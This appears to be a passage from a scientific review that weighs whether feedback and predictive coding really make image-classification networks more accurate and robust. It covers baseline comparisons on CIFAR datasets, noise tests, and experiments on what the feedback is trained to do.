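Careful training can matter more than feedback. Choksi and colleagues re-examined a recurrent predictive-coding network that Wen and colleagues had published in 2018, and its apparent advantage turned out to come largely from comparison with a poorly trained feedforward network. On CIFAR-100, the feedforward network originally scored about 60%, well below the recurrent one. Adjusting the feedforward network's learning rate raised its score to 70%, and adding a standard normalisation step brought the average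 to 72%, level with the recurrent network. The same step did not improve the recurrent network by a similar amount.

That network also did not behave as predictive coding should. Its accuracy stayed near chance until the last few rounds, and its total prediction error grew instead of shrinking. Wen and colleagues had trained its feedback connections only to help produce the right label, so the training did not penalize inaccurate predictions.

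In Choksi and colleagues' noise tests, a better feedforward design appeared to help more than feedback. At a noise level of 0.5, fifteen rounds of feedback raised VGG16's accuracy by 3 points. Without feedback, EfficientNetB0, a newer and much smaller network, was already 22 points ahead of VGG16.

CNN-F lacks a comparison with a feedforward network given the same computing budget. Two rounds of feedback require several times the computation of a single pass, and adversarial training generally works better with larger networks. The 6.5-point lead on CIFAR-10 might therefore shrink or disappear in such a comparison.

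To test whether generation itself makes a network more robust, researchers would have to keep the feedback loop the same and change only what the feedback is trained to do. Alamia and colleagues did this with their three-layer network and found that it was more robust to random noise when the feedback was trained to reconstruct lower layers than when it was trained to improve classification. They did not report the same comparison for adversarial examples.
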